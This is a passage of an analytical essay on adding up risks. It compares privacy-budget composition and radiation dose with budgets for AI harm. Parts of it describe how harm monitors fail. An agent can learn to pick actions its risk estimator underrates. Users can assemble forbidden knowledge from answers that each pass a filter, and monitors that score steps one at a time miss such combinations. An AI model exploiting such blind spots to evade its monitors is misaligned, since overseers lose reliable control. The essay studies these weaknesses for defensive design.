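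Over 100 such answers, the average total loss is 0.5. Positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of answers, reaching about 0.1 × √100 = 1. A total of 10 would require all 100 answers to be true, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^28. The zero-concentrated bound of 5.3 is the average, 0.5, plus an allowance of 4.8 standard deviations for above-average losses. Advanced composition has the same allowance but a looser bound on the average (1.05), which accounts for the whole difference between 5.3 and 5.85.

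The average loss still grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the square root doesn't prevent large totals over long runs. A total of 20 is as useless for protecting privacy as a total of 100. Designers instead fix the total and give each query a smaller share. To publish 1,000 counts within a total ε of 1, basic composition requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 on each count. Zero-concentrated accounting reduces that to about 220. Noise of that size would hardly matter in a count of a city's commuters, but it would make a count of a village's commuters useless.

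When queries differ in size, the better rules add up the squares of the epsilons. One query at ε = 1 then uses as much of the budget as 100 queries at ε = 0.1, compared with ten under basic composition. The sum of the epsilons is therefore not enough to calculate the budget used, just as the total radiation dose would not be enough to calculate risk if risk rose with the square of each dose.

### When each query depends on earlier answers

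These theorems let an analyst choose each question in light of the previous answers. But *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the analyst must fix the number of questions and the ε of each before asking the first. Hardly anyone works like that. Analysts keep going until they find something, or decide halfway through that they need only one more answer and want to use the rest of the budget on it.

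Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter takes a budget fixed in advance and, before each query, either allows the query or halts the process. A privacy odometer reports a running upper bound on the loss, without a budget. With probability 1 − δ, the bound is correct at every step.

Adding up the epsilons works for both, but the advanced formula isn't valid if we just plug in whatever epsilons the analyst happened to use. The formula limits the chance that the loss is too high at one moment chosen beforehand. An analyst who can watch the loss can stop at the worst moment, just as a gambler who can leave at any time is more likely to leave ahead than one who must stay until closing. Rogers and colleagues constructed such an analyst, who runs randomised response repeatedly and quits as soon as the loss passes the bound. They used this example to prove that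 no odometer can fully match the advanced formula, although the unavoidable gap is small.

A filter escapes this problem because it has only one threshold to protect. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, proved that a filter can allow queries for as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε*ᵢ*²) + ½Σε*ᵢ*²

stays within the budget, counting the query about to run. This is the zero-concentrated total from before, with nothing added for the freedom to change plans. With a budget of 5.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the squares may add up to 1. An analyst could ask 50 questions at ε = 0.1, realise that rougher answers would do, and ask another 200 at 0.05.

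Tracking losses even more exactly is riskier. A filter can track the full distribution of each query's possible losses, rather than a single number, and compare the combined distribution with the budget. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, proved that this filter can let the loss exceed its budget for nearly all realistic kinds of query. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that two queries can be enough to exceed it. The filter checks each possible second query as if the analyst had planned it from the start, but an analyst who picks between two permitted queries after seeing the first answer can end up with the worst parts of both loss distributions. The overshoot is limited, and Regehr and colleagues confirm that simple addition remains safe however the analyst behaves.

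*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) examines how much information a filter needs. A filter might have only the plan that the organisation drew up beforehand, or it might also receive each method of answering just before it runs, or the answers themselves. In one example, after every release there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next one will publish the whole database. A filter that receives each method in advance can stop before that release, and it allows at least 631 releases on average (leaving aside the longest one-in-a-billion runs), while a filter that has only the plan can safely allow 1.001.

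In their other example, nearly all releases reveal nothing and a rare few use up the entire budget. A filter with access to the answers stops after the first real loss and allows an average of at least 415 releases, compared with at most 1.54 for a filter with access only to the methods. Odometers benefit similarly from access to the answers. Without it, the bound they report can rise further and further above the true loss.

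Taylor and colleagues built these worst cases to make the gaps as large as possible, and the gain on an ordinary database may be slight. Using the answers is also difficult, because the stopping point then depends on what they revealed, and some intuitive rules of this kind break the privacy guarantee. Taylor and colleagues prove that no fixed rule based only on the exact loss so far and a full description of the risks ahead can meet two goals at once. It can't be safe for every process and also reliably allow even one release where a good filter could allow any number. Letting the filter make some decisions at random can help, because a release that would be too risky to allow every time may be acceptable if allowed only occasionally.

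### Why the bound is a theorem

Epsilon is calculated from the noise, whose distribution the designer chooses and so knows exactly. The proof covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, so it requires no assumptions about the data. The risk per sievert, by contrast, comes from studies that could be wrong about small doses.

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to guess what an attacker already knows, because an answer multiplies the attacker's prior odds by at most e^ε, whatever those odds were. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes this as a promise to the person in the data that holds regardless of what other studies or datasets exist. It therefore holds against the employer in Steinke's example, who knows the new employee's start date. Further analysis of the noisy answers can't weaken the guarantee either, unless the analyst goes back to the original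 data.

The theorem can't guarantee that a real system matches the mathematics. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) wrote for NIST, warns of several "privacy hazards" that arise when organisations put the method into practice. Küchler and colleagues mention two cases. Researchers extracted sensitive information from Apple's data collection by exploiting repeated observations of the same users, and others found that Google's release of location data had relied on wrong assumptions about the unit it was protecting. The sum also covers only the releases that someone adds to it, and organisations mostly report each release separately.

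### What epsilon leaves out

Epsilon limits how much a person's record can change the probability of an outcome, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcome would be, so the limit is the same for an unwanted catalogue as for an arrest. Suppose an insurer uses published health statistics to decide whom to cover, and would have a 2% chance of refusing a certain woman if her record were replaced by someone else's. With her real record and an ε of 0.1, the chance is at most 2.2%. At ε = 1, it is at most 5.4%. At a total ε of 5.3, the bound is 200 times the original 2%, which is over 100% and so rules nothing out.

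A query about shoe size and a query about HIV status can have the same ε and use the same amount of budget. Epsilon has no equivalent of the 5% risk of death per sievert, because the harm depends on what leaks, who sees it and what they do next. Somebody has to judge that harm separately when setting and dividing the budget.

The same ε can also carry different practical risks in different settings. Küchler and colleagues note that an ε people generally accept for training a machine learning model would be highly inappropriate for a single count. Attacks on a noisy count can come close to the theoretical worst case, while the best known attacks on models often fall well short of it under realistic conditions. Adding the two epsilons gives a correct upper bound on total privacy loss, but the sum is hard to interpret.

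Some harms don't depend on any one person's record. If a study finds that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer may raise every smoker's premiums, including those of smokers who never took part. Differential privacy permits this, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without any particular participant. Fluitt and colleagues add that people's separate decisions to click on links can lead to discrimination against a whole group, and that cameras that each only catch speeding drivers can together form a national surveillance network.

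## Which of their rules of addition hold for AI harm?

Radiation doses add up under the linear no-threshold model, an assumption based on studies of exposed people, while epsilons add up because of a theorem about noise that the designer chose. For most AI harm, we have neither kind of support for addition. No comparable study has followed tens of thousands of chatbot users for decades to find the harm per thousand answers, and no developer knows the distribution of harm from an agent's next action the way a statistician knows the Laplace distribution.

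Insurers add up the prices of risks, and *Insuring Every Action* applies this approach to agents. Insurers can usually check their prices against years of claims, but agents are too new to have much of a record. Developers also can't calculate an agent's failure rate from its design, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). They have to estimate it from past runs, and estimate it again whenever they replace the model. The steps in a run also depend on one another, so 100 steps from one run provide less evidence than 100 steps from separate runs.

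Probability theory supplies one rule that needs no measured slope or designed noise. It works for harms that a single action causes, such as a wrong payment or a deleted file, but not for the student's gradual loss of the ability to write, because no single essay has a probability of causing that loss.

### A rule that allows for dependence

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that action *i* causes the harm, given everything that happened before it. Before each action, the system adds *p*ᵢ to a running total, and it stops without taking the action if the total exceeds the budget B. The expected number of harms is then at most B, and so is the probability of any harm.

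Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a risk budget of 1%. Paying a known supplier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the money to the wrong place, and paying a new supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The agent can pay 100 known suppliers, or ten new ones, or 50 known and five new. It can choose the mix as it goes, depending on how earlier payments went.

The proof is short. Let Fᵢ be 1 if action *i* runs and causes harm, and 0 otherwise. The system decides whether to run the action using only the history so far. If it runs the action, the average of Fᵢ over all the ways the action could turn out is *p*ᵢ, which is also the charge. If it doesn't, the harm and the charge are both zero. So each action's expected harm equals its expected charge. Expected values add up whether or not the quantities are related, and the charges never total more than B in any run, so

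E[number of harms] = E[total charges] ≤ B.

The chance of any harm can't be larger than the expected number of harms, because the number is at least 1 whenever any harm occurs.

*CASEL* has a version that also gives each harm a severity between 0 and 1, and deducts from the budget the harm's probability multiplied by its severity. A 1 in 100 chance of a harm with severity 0.1 uses as much of the budget as a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst possible harm. This version limits the expected total severity but no longer limits the chance of any harm, since an agent could do many trivial harms within the budget.

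The proof does not require the actions to be independent. Rogers and colleagues showed that plain sums of ε values stay valid when an analyst chooses each ε during the analysis, and the same is true of plain sums of these probabilities. The charges reflect any dependence between the actions.

Suppose the agent copies a supplier's account number once and uses it for ten payments. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it copied the number wrongly, in which case all ten payments are lost. If nobody finds out until the end of the month, each payment has a charge of 1 in 1,000, and the total of 0.01 equals the expected number of lost payments, as the rule says. If the bank instead reports a failed payment at once, the later charges depend on the first payment. If it fails, the next payment has a charge of nearly 1 and the agent stops. If it succeeds, the other nine each have a charge of zero.

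In the version without reports, the chance of losing anything is only 0.1%, but a company that does lose something loses all ten payments. The budget limits the average loss and the chance of any loss, but not how much a company can lose in a bad month. A company that needs to limit that too, like the one with fifty purchasing agents, has to account for shared causes separately.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, even when the probabilities are known exactly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests such limits in a game where a player chooses among ten levers up to 25 times, and any reward above a certain size sets off an explosion that ends the game. Even when a safeguard used the true probability of an explosion for each lever and limited it to 10% per pull, the game often ended in an explosion. If every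 pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%. A total budget of 10% would allow one such pull, or ten pulls at 1%.

The budget has to run out eventually unless the risk per action keeps falling. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) considers an agent that keeps meeting situations in which it could break a safety rule. If the chance of a violation each time stays above some fixed level, however low, a violation is certain in the long run. If that level is 1 in 10,000, a 1% budget covers at most 100 such situations. An agent that rarely meets one could still work for a long time before using up the budget, because turns of harmless conversation don't count. According to the paper, a violation may not be certain if someone resets the agent's context or reminds it of the rule, or if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

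### Why there is no square-root saving

Under the better privacy rules, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 add up to 5.3 instead of 10. The risk from 100 actions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm isn't reduced in this way, and adds up to the full 1%.

The advanced formula for privacy gives a total below the sum of the epsilons because each epsilon is a maximum and the average loss is much lower. A probability of harm is already an average, so the sum of the probabilities needs no such reduction. Suppose each of 100 actions causes either no harm or one harm, with a mean of 0.0001. Adding up the probabilities gives 0.01 expected harms. Counting the worst each action could do, which is the equivalent of adding up the epsilons, would give 100.

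Substituting *p* for ε in that formula, with δ = 10⁻⁵, would give a seriously misleading answer. The last column below assumes the actions are independent.

| Number of actions at 1 in 10,000 | Sum of the probabilities | Advanced formula, misapplied | Actual chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.48% | 0.995% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 4.8% | 63% |

The sum is close to the truth for small budgets, which are the ones anybody would want for a serious harm. This is often so for dependent actions too. Freedman (1974), in *The Poisson Approximation for Dependent Events*, considered events that each have a small probability given the past, where those probabilities add up to roughly the same total *a* every time. The number of events then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a*, so the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^−*a*. For *a* = 0.01 that is 0.995%, and the plain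 sum overstates the risk by a mere 0.005 percentage points. (The ten payments to one account don't meet Freedman's condition. Once the bank has reported a failure, the probability of another is close to 1.)

A square root does appear when harms are minor enough for a company to tolerate many of them, but it makes the budget tighter. *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law* (Freedman, 1973) proved that the total of many dependent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, tends to stay close to the sum of their expected values given the past. If the expected number of small errors is 100, the actual number typically varies by about √100, or 10, in either direction. A company that wanted to be nearly sure of having no more than 100 errors would therefore have to set its budget at an expected 75 or so.

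### Charges that are too low

So far we have assumed that each charge equals the true probability of harm. If every charge is ten times too low, an account that stops at B has allowed an expected harm of up to 10B, and a recorded 1% could be a real 10%. A developer who knew the size of the error could divide the budget by ten and accept that the agent will do a tenth as much work. But the size of the error is usually unknown. Even Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare misuse were sometimes off by more than a factor of ten. A single large error can also exceed the whole budget. If an action has a 5% chance of harm and the monitor scores it at zero, it uses five times a 1% budget without appearing in the account.

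Risk estimates that are right on average can still give the wrong total, because the actions an agent takes are not a representative sample of those it could take. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, each with a true risk of 1 in 1,000. The monitor scores half of them at 0.1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1.9 in 1,000, so its average is exactly right. If the agent takes only the 500 low-scoring actions, the account is charged 0.05, a tenth of the expected 0.5 harms.

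*CASEL* similarly warns that its own threshold is valid for the whole set of actions that pass it, but not for a smaller selection from that set. In the paper's simulation, 54% of the actions the agent carried out directly had a true expected harm above the charge, and the harm from direct actions exceeded the budget by 10% or 2%, depending on the size of the budget. The overruns were small, presumably because most of the simulated errors were random and cancelled out. A real monitor that has never encountered a certain kind of harm will make the same mistake every time, so its errors will not cancel out.

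To get charges that are reliably high enough, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a set of theories about the world. Each theory gives its own probability that an action will do harm, and the system takes the highest figure from any theory that is still reasonably plausible given the data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is no lower than the true probability at any step, as long as the true theory was in the original set. An account that used such charges would keep the chance of any harm to at most B + δ.

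This could be a good answer in principle, but the committee was hard to tune in the lever game. When it included fairly implausible theories, it rejected almost every action. When it included only the leading theories, it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They also ask how to handle errors in a learned estimator, including the possibility that the agent learns to find actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. I expect that possibility to matter most in practice, because the agent would then be seeking out the underestimated actions that, in the selection problem above, it picks only by chance.

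### Two pieces that are harmless alone

Assembly from parts looks at first like a counterexample to the stopping rule. Suppose a company's safe has the code 4711, and the company stores it as two numbers. A computer picked the first number, 8206, at random. The second, 2917, is the last four digits of 4711 + 8206. Either number alone is four random digits, and nobody can learn anything about the code from it. Anyone who has both can recover the code by subtraction and open the safe.

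An assistant gives a user the first number on Monday and the second on Thursday. If it judges each answer without looking back, it charges zero twice, the account stands at zero, and the user has the code. But zero was the wrong charge for Thursday. The rule requires the probability of harm given everything before, and after Monday's answer, Thursday's answer is certain to reveal the code. The correct charges are 0 and 1, and any budget below 1 blocks the second answer. (Even Monday's charge should be a little above zero, because the user might already have got the second number from a colleague.)

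The rule still holds, but it is much harder to use because it now depends on recognizing when an earlier answer matters to a later request.

A careless privacy accountant would also miscount the privacy loss from the same two numbers. Each has an ε of 0 when released alone, so the accountant would add them and get 0, but together they reveal everything. Basic composition doesn't apply here because both numbers depend on the same random draw, 8206. Statisticians avoid the problem by drawing fresh noise for each answer, so that an ε assigned without looking at earlier answers is still valid once those answers are known. AI developers have no equivalent, because nobody designs an assistant's answers so that the danger of one is unrelated to the danger of the next.

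Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of the two-number problem: two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if it requires a capability from each. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. The more useful finding is that, of 900 runs from public tests of agents with several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together. These were ordinary dependencies, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure isn't a rate of harm. But it suggests that a monitor that scores steps one at a time will often lack information it needs.

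Once someone has listed which combinations lead to which results, a computer can quickly work out everything that a given set of capabilities can reach. Writing the list is the hard part, because 1,000 kinds of action form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a person would have to know which few of them are dangerous.

Being cautious instead means refusing many innocent requests. Yu and colleagues prove that a monitor that gives the same scores to a harmful history and a harmless one must stop both equally often. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for the second number already have the first, and the assistant can't tell who they are. To keep the code from leaking in more than 1% of requests, it must refuse at least 90% of them, including 90% of the innocent ones.

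### Counting what the answers reveal

A person can assemble harmful knowledge from answers that each pass a filter. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) address this problem with probably the most direct borrowing from differential privacy so far. They argue that filters that check one answer at a time have the same weakness as early privacy methods such as *k*-anonymity.

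Their measure starts with someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question and already has some idea of it. Let *b* be the person's confidence in a forbidden answer before talking to the assistant, and *c* the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

*c* × ln(*c*/*b*),

summed over all the forbidden answers. The logarithm resembles a privacy loss. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by *c* because a ratio treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as equal to a rise from 10% to 90%, although only the second leaves the person fairly sure of anything. With the extra factor, the leakage is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second. Averaging over the different answers that the assistant might give yields the *expected impermissible information leakage*. Becoming surer of a permitted answer doesn't count, even if it is false.

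Suppose a defence keeps the expected leakage of any one answer to at most ε (which here is a limit on average leakage, and not the privacy parameter). For *k* questions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is at most

*k*ε + a term for dependence between the answers.

There is no square root, as expected for a quantity that is already an average. The dependence term measures how much each answer has in common with the earlier ones beyond what the secret explains. It is zero if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, or if the secret fully determines them.

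The safe code shows why the dependence term is needed. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely at first, each number alone leaks nothing, so *k*ε is zero. But someone who knows the code and the first number can work out the second exactly, which makes the dependence term ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The two numbers together leak exactly that much. A developer who left the term out would calculate a total leak of zero and wrongly conclude that the code was safe.

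The theorem is also restricted to questions fixed in advance. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the attacker can open a new conversation for each question, so the defence can't use earlier answers. In an ordinary conversation, people choose the next question after reading the last answer. Counting each answer by what it adds to the history would deal with this, but the developer would again need to know what each one adds.

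Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response as an example of a possible defence. The assistant gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise gives a reply that reveals nothing, such as an empty one. This multiplies the expected leakage by *t*, so the developer sets *t* to ε divided by the largest expected leakage any single question could cause. Suppose that maximum is 1.98 and the developer wants to limit total leakage to 0.2 over 20 questions whose dependence term is zero. The limit per answer, ε, is then 0.01 and *t* is about 0.005, so the assistant would give its real answer to about one question in 200.

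Honest users would also get only one answer in 200. Their expected benefit falls by exactly the factor *t* wherever the defence operates, so a developer would surely want to confine the defence to a few dangerous subjects. *t* is also hard to find, because the developer needs the worst case over all possible questions and everything an attacker might already believe.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that every defence that meets the leakage bound, even one that wastes fewer answers, limits what an honest user can learn. The limit is ε, plus whatever the forbidden answer would leave unknown about the user's own question, plus any information that makes an attacker surer of permitted answers. A pastry cook's questions have almost nothing to do with the forbidden one, so the limit hardly affects the cook. A toxicologist's question may be nearly the same as the forbidden one, and then the defence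 has to withhold most of what the toxicologist wants to know. This seems to me the strongest result in the paper, because it would hold even if someone solved the estimation problem.

In later work, *CASEL* and Yu and colleagues count harmful events instead of information, and other researchers have measured how leakage grows in practice. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tested 60 artificial firms that disguised their prices and costs before sending them to a language model. Each firm asked 16 questions that all included the same product. When a firm used a fresh key or fresh noise for each question, an attacker recovered more of the true figures as the number of questions grew. When it reused one secret throughout, the leakage stayed near the level for a single question. The connection between the answers limited the total leakage in this test, whereas it caused all the harm in the case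 of the safe code.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed groups of agents for up to 20 turns while an adversary tried to learn protected information. In 970 runs, the agents disclosed 311 protected values through their behaviour, 188 of them between the first turn and the third. Later turns added much less. Spread evenly, the same total would be 0.016 disclosures per turn, or about 0.05 per run after three turns. The agents had disclosed 0.21 per run by then, over four times as much.

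## What should count as one unit of AI harm?

Adding up harms is useful only once someone has decided what the numbers measure. Radiation protection uses effective dose, which *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) describes as a risk-adjusted measure that lets people compare different exposures with the same limit. AI harm has no agreed equivalent, and the candidate units give very different totals for the same day.

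Suppose a household assistant answers questions, writes emails and pays bills. One day its user sends 200 messages over 90 minutes. The assistant pays three bills, advises on whether two medicines are safe to take together, answers a question about pesticides, and keeps the user company for half an hour. The table shows how this use would be recorded in five possible units, with invented figures explained below.

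| Unit | Charge for the day | Adds to | Fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a named event | 0.0003 (payment to the wrong account) | Other chances of the same event | Repeated chance |
| Expected loss | $1.06 | Any loss with an agreed price | Repeated chance, some population spread |
| Dangerous information | 0.015 bits | Bits about the same forbidden question | Assembly from parts |
| Classifier's risk score | 0.2 | Scores from the same classifier and category | None without further work |
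| Exposure | 200 messages or 90 minutes | Any other messages or minutes | Gradual build-up, if time predicts harm |

### What each unit can measure

One possible unit is the probability of a specific harmful event. If each payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to the wrong account, three payments add 0.0003 to the total. Aviation has long used a similar unit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites US rules requiring that failures that would prevent safe continued flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Developers can estimate such a probability from test runs or logs if the event is common enough to show up in them. The unit also works for harm assembled from several actions if the estimate takes earlier actions into account. It becomes unclear when the total combines different events, because 0.01 could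 mean a 1% chance of an embarrassing email or a 1% chance of losing the rent money.

Expected loss deals with this by multiplying each probability by the size of the harm. This follows an international safety standard, quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), that defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a misdirected bill costs $200, the three payments add 6 cents of expected loss. If the advice about medicines has a one in a million chance of taking ten healthy years from the user, the expected loss is about five minutes of healthy life. To combine the two, someone has to put a dollar value on a healthy year. At $100,000, the advice adds $1, about 17 times as much as the payments. The NRC calculates its price for avoided radiation similarly, multiplying what society will pay to prevent a death by the risk of fatal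 cancer per unit of dose.

Murray and colleagues estimate losses from cyberattacks when records are scarce by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each, first without AI and then with it. A computer then draws many combinations of values from those ranges to produce a spread of yearly losses. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), expresses the risk of each scenario as expected economic damage per year.

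The averages are the only figures from such a model that are safe to add. Suppose two unrelated harms each have a 4% chance of costing $1 million. A company can be 95% sure of losing nothing from either one alone, but not from both together, because the chance of at least one is 7.8%. The expected losses are $40,000 each and correctly add up to $80,000.

A yearly figure for a whole model is also hard to convert into a charge for one message. If a model answers a billion messages a year and does $10 million of damage, the average is one cent per message, but an account that used this average would charge a request for a soup recipe as much as a request from an attacker. Murray and colleagues also don't claim their method covers diffuse harms that develop over time, such as labour market disruption. For population spread, expected loss works only where somebody can trace the losses, which might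 be possible for sellers that a marketplace pushed down its rankings.

The size of a loss depends on what we compare the outcome with. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. If we compare each treatment only with no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other, and get 16% for the first and 20% for the second. An assistant that gives mediocre medical advice is like the first treatment. The harm counted against it is zero if the user would otherwise have had no advice, and above zero if the user would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist.

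For dangerous knowledge, the leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If the answer about pesticides raises the user's confidence in a forbidden answer from 10% to 11%, the leakage is 0.11 × log₂(1.1), or about 0.015 bits. A user's confidence can't be observed directly, so Glukhov and colleagues had a language model stand in for the person and compared its confidence before and after, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Bits should be added only when they concern the same forbidden question, because one bit about a poison may be far more dangerous than one bit about a padlock. The sum also needs an allowance for answers that depend on each other. The measure doesn't cover harms that reveal no dangerous knowledge, such as a misdirected payment.

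Classifier scores would be the easiest data to collect for a harm budget. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free model that checks text and images, describes each score as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content belongs to a category such as violence or self-harm. The score isn't the probability that anyone gets hurt. A lesson on a massacre may score high for violence, and OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. At best, adding up the scores estimates how many messages fall into a category. To estimate harm from that total, a developer would also need to know how often such messages lead to harm.

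Minutes and messages are simple to count and can always be added together, but they don't measure what happened in them. They resemble absorbed dose before it is weighted for type of radiation and organ. Exposure is still the only one of the five that records anything useful about the half hour of company, because no message in it need contain a harmful event, a secret or a flagged phrase. Studies of users would have to establish whether the minutes predict harm.

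### Weights for graver harms and younger users

Effective dose can weight different tissues on one scale because the harm is mostly cancer, whichever organ it starts in. AI harms have no such common outcome. A developer could still assign a weight of 1 to emptying a user's savings and 0.01 to revealing a phone number, so that 100 revealed phone numbers would count as much as one user's lost savings. But it's hard to imagine what study could show that the right number was 100 and not 10,000.

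Yu and colleagues avoid the question. Their ledger covers five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, and harmful financial, irreversible, social and security-related actions. The total goes from 0 to 1 at the first event of any kind. This makes sense if an agent should stop at the first harm, but an unwanted message to a colleague then counts as much as an unauthorised bank transfer, and a second harm adds nothing. They did choose weights for the separate score that they use to decide when to stop the agent, where a financial action adds 0.35 and a message 0.12. Poor weights in that score make the system less useful but don't break its guarantee, because Yu and colleagues set the stopping point by checking it against the ledger. If the ledger used poor weights, nothing else in the system would catch the mistake.

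Radiation protection offers a better model for children than giving harm to them a heavier weight. The ICRP publishes separate figures for six age groups, from three months to adulthood, for converting swallowed or inhaled material into dose, because a child's organs are smaller and retain substances differently. These figures correct the measurement, while the rules on how much people may receive add the extra caution. For example, the NRC's 2026 proposal would bar minors and women who have declared a pregnancy from the new scheme that would allow doses above the yearly limit.

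By analogy, a minor would have a smaller budget and ordinary charges. For one person's account, halving the budget has the same effect as doubling every charge. But a smaller budget keeps minors' and adults' records comparable, and if research later shows that the budget was wrong, the developer can change it without recalculating old charges. A single reduction for all harms would be crude, though, because a 14-year-old may be more at risk than an adult from a chatbot that encourages dependence, and less at risk from a misdirected payment because they have little money to lose.

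Some people would also give more weight to certain kinds of risk. Beckers and colleagues point out that most of us feel differently about a policy that is sure to harm one particular person than about one that spreads the same expected harm over everyone. We also object more when the 1,000 people harmed all come from one poor community. They discuss a proposal to replace each probability *p* with a weighted version, *w*(*p*), before adding.

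Weighting the risk of each action separately would badly distort a running total of harm. For example, the weighting *w*(*p*) = √*p* exaggerates small risks. One action with a 1% risk adds 0.1, while 100 actions with a risk of 1 in 10,000 add 0.01 each, or 1 in total, although the overall risk is practically the same. A developer could cut the recorded harm by a factor of ten just by logging the same activity in larger steps. Any weighting of this kind has to apply once, to a person's total risk.

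It is also unclear who should choose the weights. A developer knows its product best but has an interest in setting low weights for the harms that product tends to cause. In radiation protection, the independent ICRP sets the weights, using studies of exposed people. The evidence about AI is much weaker. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,200 incidents, but Hoffmann warns that it depends on journalists and so overrepresents whatever attracts attention. Weights based on the database would therefore partly reflect news coverage.

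Murray and colleagues use expert judgement, which is probably the best source for now. But few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm well, so the researchers are also exploring the use of language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. Experts can estimate how much money a fraud costs or how long an illness lasts, but they have no special authority on how many leaked phone numbers are as bad as a lost pension. An independent public body would have a better claim to decide that, ideally after asking the people who bear the risks.

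### One total or several budgets

Separate budgets avoid most of these exchange rates. A company could allow a 1% chance of a misdirected payment and a 1% chance of a leak of private data without deciding how many leaks are as bad as one misdirected payment. The chance of any of the budgeted harms is at most the sum of the budgets, so five budgets of 1% limit it to 5%. A single budget of 5% sets the same overall limit but would let an agent run a 5% chance of misdirecting a payment.

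Radiation protection combines cancer risks into one total but sets separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye. The NRC's proposed scheme for exceeding yearly limits leaves out the lens limit because the risk to the lens is uncertain. An AI developer could similarly combine all financial losses into one total and keep separate totals for leaks, dangerous information and hours of companionship.

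Separate accounts can also allow for differences in measurement quality. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the classifier's accuracy on text at 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rare categories tend to do worse on this scale, so part of the gap may come from the test data. In one combined total, errors in the less reliable scores would obscure the information in the more reliable ones.

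The weakness is that the categories are a matter of choice. OpenAI's classifier has 13, and a budget of 1% for each would allow an overall risk of up to 13%. Splitting violence into five types, each with its own 1%, would raise that to 17% without changing what the assistant does. A developer therefore needs to set the overall limit first and then divide it among the categories, as statisticians do with a privacy budget.

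### How small errors use up a budget

Suppose a classifier gives harmless messages an average score of 0.001. That figure is realistic. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86, and self-harm still scores 0.0011 even though the classifier doesn't flag it. A user who sends 200 harmless messages a day adds 0.2 a day to their total and uses up a budget of 1 in five days.

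The total error from a bias like this grows in proportion to the number of messages, *n*. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with √*n*. In the next table, scores for harmless messages are independent, with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Harmless messages | Time at 200 a day | Total from bias | Typical random error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
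| 1,000 | 5 days | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 days | 10 | 1 |
| 73,000 | 1 year | 73 | 2.7 |

Over the first 100 messages, random error and bias contribute about equally to the error in the total. After that, bias contributes more, even though it is only a tenth as large as the random error on any one message. Some bias is almost unavoidable because scores can't go below zero, so any error on a message with no risk makes its score too high.

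The usual remedy is calibration, which means adjusting scores to match real frequencies, so that 20% of the messages scored 0.2 turn out to be harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine models that check for harmful content. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. The gap averaged 14.4 percentage points for the best model at judging users' messages and 11.4 for the best at judging answers. Anything above 10 usually counts as poor. Most models were overconfident, and high accuracy didn't prevent it. On messages written to get round safety rules, WildGuard scored 92.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, but its calibration gap was 34.9 points.

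Liu and colleagues reduced the gaps in two ways. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's confidence levels by one constant chosen using labelled examples, worked better for answers. Contextual calibration, which corrects for the bias a model has towards one verdict before it sees real content, worked better for users' messages.

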